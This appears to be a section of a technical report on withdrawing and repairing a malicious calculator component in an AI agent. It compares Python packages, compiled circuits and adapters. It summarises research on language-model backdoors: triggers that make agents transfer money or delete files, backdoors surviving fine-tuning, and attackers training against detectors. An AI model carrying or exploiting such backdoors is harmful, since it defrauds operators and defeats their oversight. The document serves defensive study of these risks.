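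### Running the function in a separate model

The company could put the circuit or adapter in a separate small model without tools and let the main agent send it calculations. This would stop the hostile weights from requesting payments, but the calculator would be a tool again, because the host would have to pass it the numbers, wait for an answer and put it into the agent's context. Costa and colleagues describe their own isolated model as a tool. The adapters that Zhang and colleagues generate from descriptions already work much like this, running on a small model that other programs call.

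If a separate model does the calculation, the main model has to pause for the result, and nobody can read the separate model's weights. For arithmetic, a few lines of Python in a sandbox are a better choice because they are just as confined and an auditor can read them.

The tradeoff is better for a function that is hard to program, such as deciding whether an email is urgent. The company can restrict the separate model to two outputs, "urgent" and "not urgent". If its weights are malicious, the model can mislabel emails, which might delay an important one, but it can't send any.

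## Patching and withdrawing a bad component

If the company discovers that its calculator has been adding up one supplier's invoices wrongly, it has to stop using the calculator, replace it and correct whatever the errors have already affected.

### Withdrawing a package

If the calculator is a Python package, the repair takes five steps.

1. Whoever found the problem reports it, and a vulnerability database publishes an advisory that names the bad versions.
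2. The registry removes those versions so that nobody else can install them. Copies on users' machines stay where they are.
3. The author publishes a fixed version, or users go back to an earlier one.
4. The company updates its lockfile, which lists the exact version and hash of every dependency, and reinstalls the tool everywhere. If the lockfile still names the bad version, a machine with a cached copy may install it again.
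5. The company replaces every password and key that the package could have read.

The company also has to recalculate the totals it has already paid. This is fairly easy with a tool, because a log of tool calls can record every sum the calculator returned.

Some agent tools have no lockfile. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which a skill's script named a dependency without giving a version, so the installer fetched the newest version each time the script ran. The dependency was harmless or didn't exist yet during review, and the author could add malicious code later without changing the skill's own files. A fixed version would also be installed the next time the script ran.

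### Who keeps the bad version

Registries usually remove malware from popular packages within hours. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a September 2025 attack on chalk, debug and around a dozen other npm packages, which together have more than two billion downloads a week. The attacker published altered versions, and npm removed them after about two hours.

A flaw in legitimate software can take much longer to repair, because someone has to write and test a fix. GitHub announced its fix for npm's trusted publishing almost four months after receiving the report.

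Many users don't install available fixes. Log4j, a Java library for recording what a program does, once had a severe flaw called Log4Shell that let outsiders run code. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports that developers downloaded Log4j nearly 300 million times in 2025, and that about 13% of those downloads contained the flaw, almost four years after the fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025* reports that the share ranged from 8% in Brazil and France to 29% in India. Across all software, about 95% of downloads with vulnerable components had a safer version available.

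These figures count downloads, not running systems, and an automated build may download the same file many times. They also concern an accidental flaw, and the flawed versions stayed available. If a registry removes a malicious calculator, it prevents new downloads, so fewer users should end up with the bad version.

### Waiting before an update

Automatic updates reduce the number of people on old versions, but they spread attacks as readily as fixes. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 study of tools that propose updates automatically. Projects with these tools updated their dependencies 1.6 times as often as projects without them, but accepted only about a third of the proposed updates.

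A common compromise is a cooldown, which means waiting a few days before installing a new version. In *package managers need to cool down* (2026), William Woodruff examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had an attack window of less than a week, so a seven-day cooldown would have blocked most of them. According to Datadog Security Labs, a one-day cooldown would have been enough to stop the malicious versions of Axios, a popular JavaScript library, from spreading.

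Few projects used cooldowns while they were optional. Tanaka's team studied 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing updates, and found that only 135 (9%) had adopted its cooldown by the end of April 2026. Most adopters chose seven days. In July, Dependabot began waiting three days by default (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Security updates skip the wait, but only if someone has identified them as security fixes.

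A three-day cooldown would have outlasted the attacks on LiteLLM, Postman's MCP server and the Claude Code extension. It would probably have been too short for postmark-mcp, and even three weeks would have been too short for XZ Utils. The editor VS Code waits only two hours before updating extensions automatically, and the fake Claude Code extension was available in Cursor for much longer than that.

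GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against backdoors that stay dormant, as one in a calculator could.

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that cooldowns rely on other people installing the new version first and getting hacked. The LiteLLM case supports this, since FutureSearch found the malware after it crashed the company's machine. But researchers and automated scanners can examine a release before anyone installs it, and they would still have time to do so if everyone waited. The essay proposes instead that registries hold new uploads in a queue, which would delay them for everyone. Debian already does something similar, keeping new packages in its "unstable" version for two to ten days before they move to "testing".

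A seven-day delay in adopting new versions has almost no downside for a calculator, which rarely needs one. Schneider (2026) calls the delay "zero-cost" in *Dependency cooldowns*, which is too strong for software in general because ordinary bug fixes also have to wait.

### Going back to clean weights

With weights, the simplest repair is to stop loading the bad file and return to one the company still trusts.

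In form C, the company removes the adapter, checks the hash of IBM's checkpoint and runs it alone. If the company has merged the adapter into the checkpoint, it should reload the original checkpoint instead of subtracting the adapter's numbers, because rounding could leave small differences.

In form B, the company has to discard the stranger's whole checkpoint and download IBM's. A circuit in a sidecar file would be as easy to remove as an adapter. Because Sah's circuit occupies its own dimensions, someone could also cut it out of the merged file, but any other changes the stranger made would remain.

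Going back takes more work if the company has since trained the merged model on its own invoices, because it would have to repeat that training on IBM's version.

If the problem is in Granite itself, the company needs a version from before the poisoning, but perhaps nobody knows when the poisoning happened. That version would also lack later improvements.

Replacing the model may not be enough. Matsuoka points out that a malicious skill or an instruction planted in the agent's memory would remain. If the agent's credentials allow it to change backups, the company may restore a contaminated version. The company should therefore keep a clean checkpoint and its hash somewhere the agent can't write.

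If the calculator is a circuit or adapter, removing it leaves the model doing its ordinary, unreliable arithmetic without showing an error, whereas a call to a missing Python tool produces one. The company therefore has to pause payments or install another calculator before it removes the old one.

### Training a backdoor away

If the company has no clean version to go back to, it can try to train the backdoor out of the model. In *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known early study of this, backdoors survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. Adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognize their triggers better.

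Several studies in 2026 had more success by adding a second backdoor with a known trigger. The defender then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

#### Dummy backdoors

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested this on models that answered harmful requests when a trigger was present. They installed the dummy backdoor with 200 examples and removed it with 200. In one Llama model, the unknown trigger's success rate fell from 83.84% to 1.01%. Ordinary safety fine-tuning reduced it only to 57.58%, and compressing the weights to 4 bits hardly changed it.

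The defender needs to know what kind of behaviour to remove, but not the trigger. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user didn't reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests.

#### Decontaminating an agent

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to take an action, such as transferring money or deleting files, in response to a trigger, such as the user being in a certain city or writing in a certain language. They assumed that the defender knew neither the trigger nor the action.

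In 115 experiments, installing the defender's backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Some of the others survived, and in some cases the original trigger began to set off the defender's chosen action instead. Training away the defender's backdoor then removed almost all the surviving backdoors. In 35 of 40 runs, the original attack's success rate ended below 5%.

Models with several backdoors were harder to clean. When two to four had been installed together, adding the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of them. Removing that backdoor afterwards brought 19 of 21 tested cases below 5%. Finding one of the original triggers and training it away usually removed the others too, in 52 of 60 cases.

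#### Why some backdoors resist

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, put eight backdoors into models from three families and removed them one at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training away the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", survived the removal of almost any other backdoor.

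Bouger and colleagues measured how removing each backdoor changed the model's activations. Removing one backdoor tended to remove a second one too when it changed the activations in much the same way as removing the second directly. In the larger Llama model, the rank correlation between the distance separating these two changes and the second backdoor's remaining success averaged 0.929, where 1 would be a perfect match.

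Training on the same kind of text without any triggers removed none of the backdoors, so further training on ordinary invoices may not help the company either. All the triggers were sequences of three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern, which a supplier's name might not fit.

#### Pruning neurons

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) changed the weights directly instead of retraining the model. Their method searches for strings that make the model answer harmful requests, finds the neurons that respond unusually to those strings, and greatly reduces those neurons' weights. It alters only about 0.1% of neurons.

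Across five models and four kinds of attack, the average success rate fell from 65.18% to 2.90%. Two of the attacks edit weights directly, but all four aim to make the model give harmful answers. The defender has to know this goal, because the search needs examples of requests the model should refuse.

Mahmoud and colleagues instead suppressed features of the activations, and no single feature worked for every backdoor. Suppressing one feature eliminated a backdoor that made the model refuse ordinary requests but had no effect on one that made it misjudge sentiment.

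#### An attacker who expects the treatment

None of these studies tested a backdoor designed to survive the defence being tested. This is a serious gap, since Khilar's detector failed completely once the attacker trained against it. Huang and colleagues cite work from 2026 on backdoors built to persist through several rounds of fine-tuning. Bouger and colleagues warn that an attacker could choose a backdoor whose removal requires unusual changes to the model. Iwahana and colleagues point out that the attacker doesn't control which dummy the defender installs, which makes evasion harder but doesn't rule it out.

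If the company suspected an adder, it could train Granite to give wrong totals after a nonsense word, then train it to give correct ones. Iwahana's main experiments concerned harmful answers, so this is only a plausible extension.

Ordinary training would probably fail on a compiled circuit. A silent circuit adds exactly zero to the output, so training has almost nothing to adjust in it. Deleting the circuit is simpler and more reliable.

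The last resort is to retrain from clean data. Retraining an adapter may take little compute, but someone first has to find and remove the poisoned examples, or the backdoor will come back. Only IBM could realistically retrain Granite itself.

### Testing the repair

The researchers could measure their success because they knew the triggers. If the company doesn't know its trigger, it can confirm that its own dummy backdoor is gone but can't directly check whether the original is.

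Even when the trigger is known, the company should test other inputs. Li's search found mostly gibberish strings, but on each of the five models these worked about as well as the attackers' own triggers, with average success rates within three percentage points. The company should therefore run the search again after the repair and try variations on the trigger. It also needs many tests, because even if 99 triggered prompts all produced correct answers, the true failure rate could still be about 3%.

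A repaired model can behave well and still retain traces of the backdoor. Huang and colleagues examined one such model's internal activity and found signs that it still detected the original trigger. This leaves open whether later training could bring the bad behaviour back.

A repair can also damage the rest of the model, because the same weights are used for many tasks. Iwahana and colleagues tested an existing defence, BEEAR, which cut a backdoor's success rate to 8.08% but lowered the model's helpfulness score from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. Their own method usually preserved the score, though one Mistral model's score fell from 4.63 to 4.04. Li and colleagues' models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks, but performance collapsed when the team reduced the selected neurons' weights too far.

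After changing the shared weights, the company has to retest everything the agent does, including reading invoices, choosing tools and resisting hostile text. The old signature and audit also no longer apply to the new checkpoint. By contrast, fixing a Python calculator takes little more than reviewing the changed lines and testing the arithmetic.

### Copies that nobody can recall

When a hub removes an open checkpoint, everyone who has downloaded it keeps a copy. The same is true of packages, but their users often have lockfiles and scanners that compare installed versions with advisories. People also fine-tune checkpoints, merge them with others or compress them, and publish the many resulting derivatives under new names.

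A hash identifies exact copies of a file, such as the malicious GGUF file on Ollama, but not compressed or fine-tuned versions. Those versions may still contain the backdoor, since ordinary training doesn't reliably remove one. Their publishers may not know about it, and the author of the original can't force them to replace their versions.

A bill of materials that names the base checkpoint would help users find affected derivatives, if publishers filled it in honestly. Nobody appears to have measured how many people keep using a withdrawn checkpoint, but judging by the Log4j figures, a warning alone probably wouldn't reach everyone.

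Hosted models avoid most of this problem. The provider can replace the weights on its own servers, and every customer's next request goes to the new version. But customers who depended on the old version's behaviour may have no time to retest, and a bad replacement reaches everyone at once.

### What each form takes to withdraw

| Task | A: Python tool | B: circuit in a checkpoint | C: adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
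| Stop the bad function | Disable or replace the package | Replace the whole checkpoint, or delete the sidecar file | Stop loading the adapter |
| Check that it has gone | Compare installed versions and hashes | Compare the checkpoint with IBM's hash | Compare the checkpoint with IBM's hash |
| Repair it instead of removing it | Edit the code | Correct the program and compile it again | Find the bad examples and retrain |
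| Clean up afterwards | Replace exposed keys and recalculate past totals | Check what the agent did and recalculate past totals | Check what the agent did and recalculate past totals |

The adapter is at least as easy to remove as the package, but much harder to repair. A compiled circuit is easy to remove and repair if the company has the source program and keeps the circuit in its own file. In forms B and C, the company also has to replace any keys that the agent could have read.

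If IBM had trained the function into Granite itself, the company would have no separate part to remove. It would have to wait for a new version from IBM, or change the shared weights and retest the whole agent.
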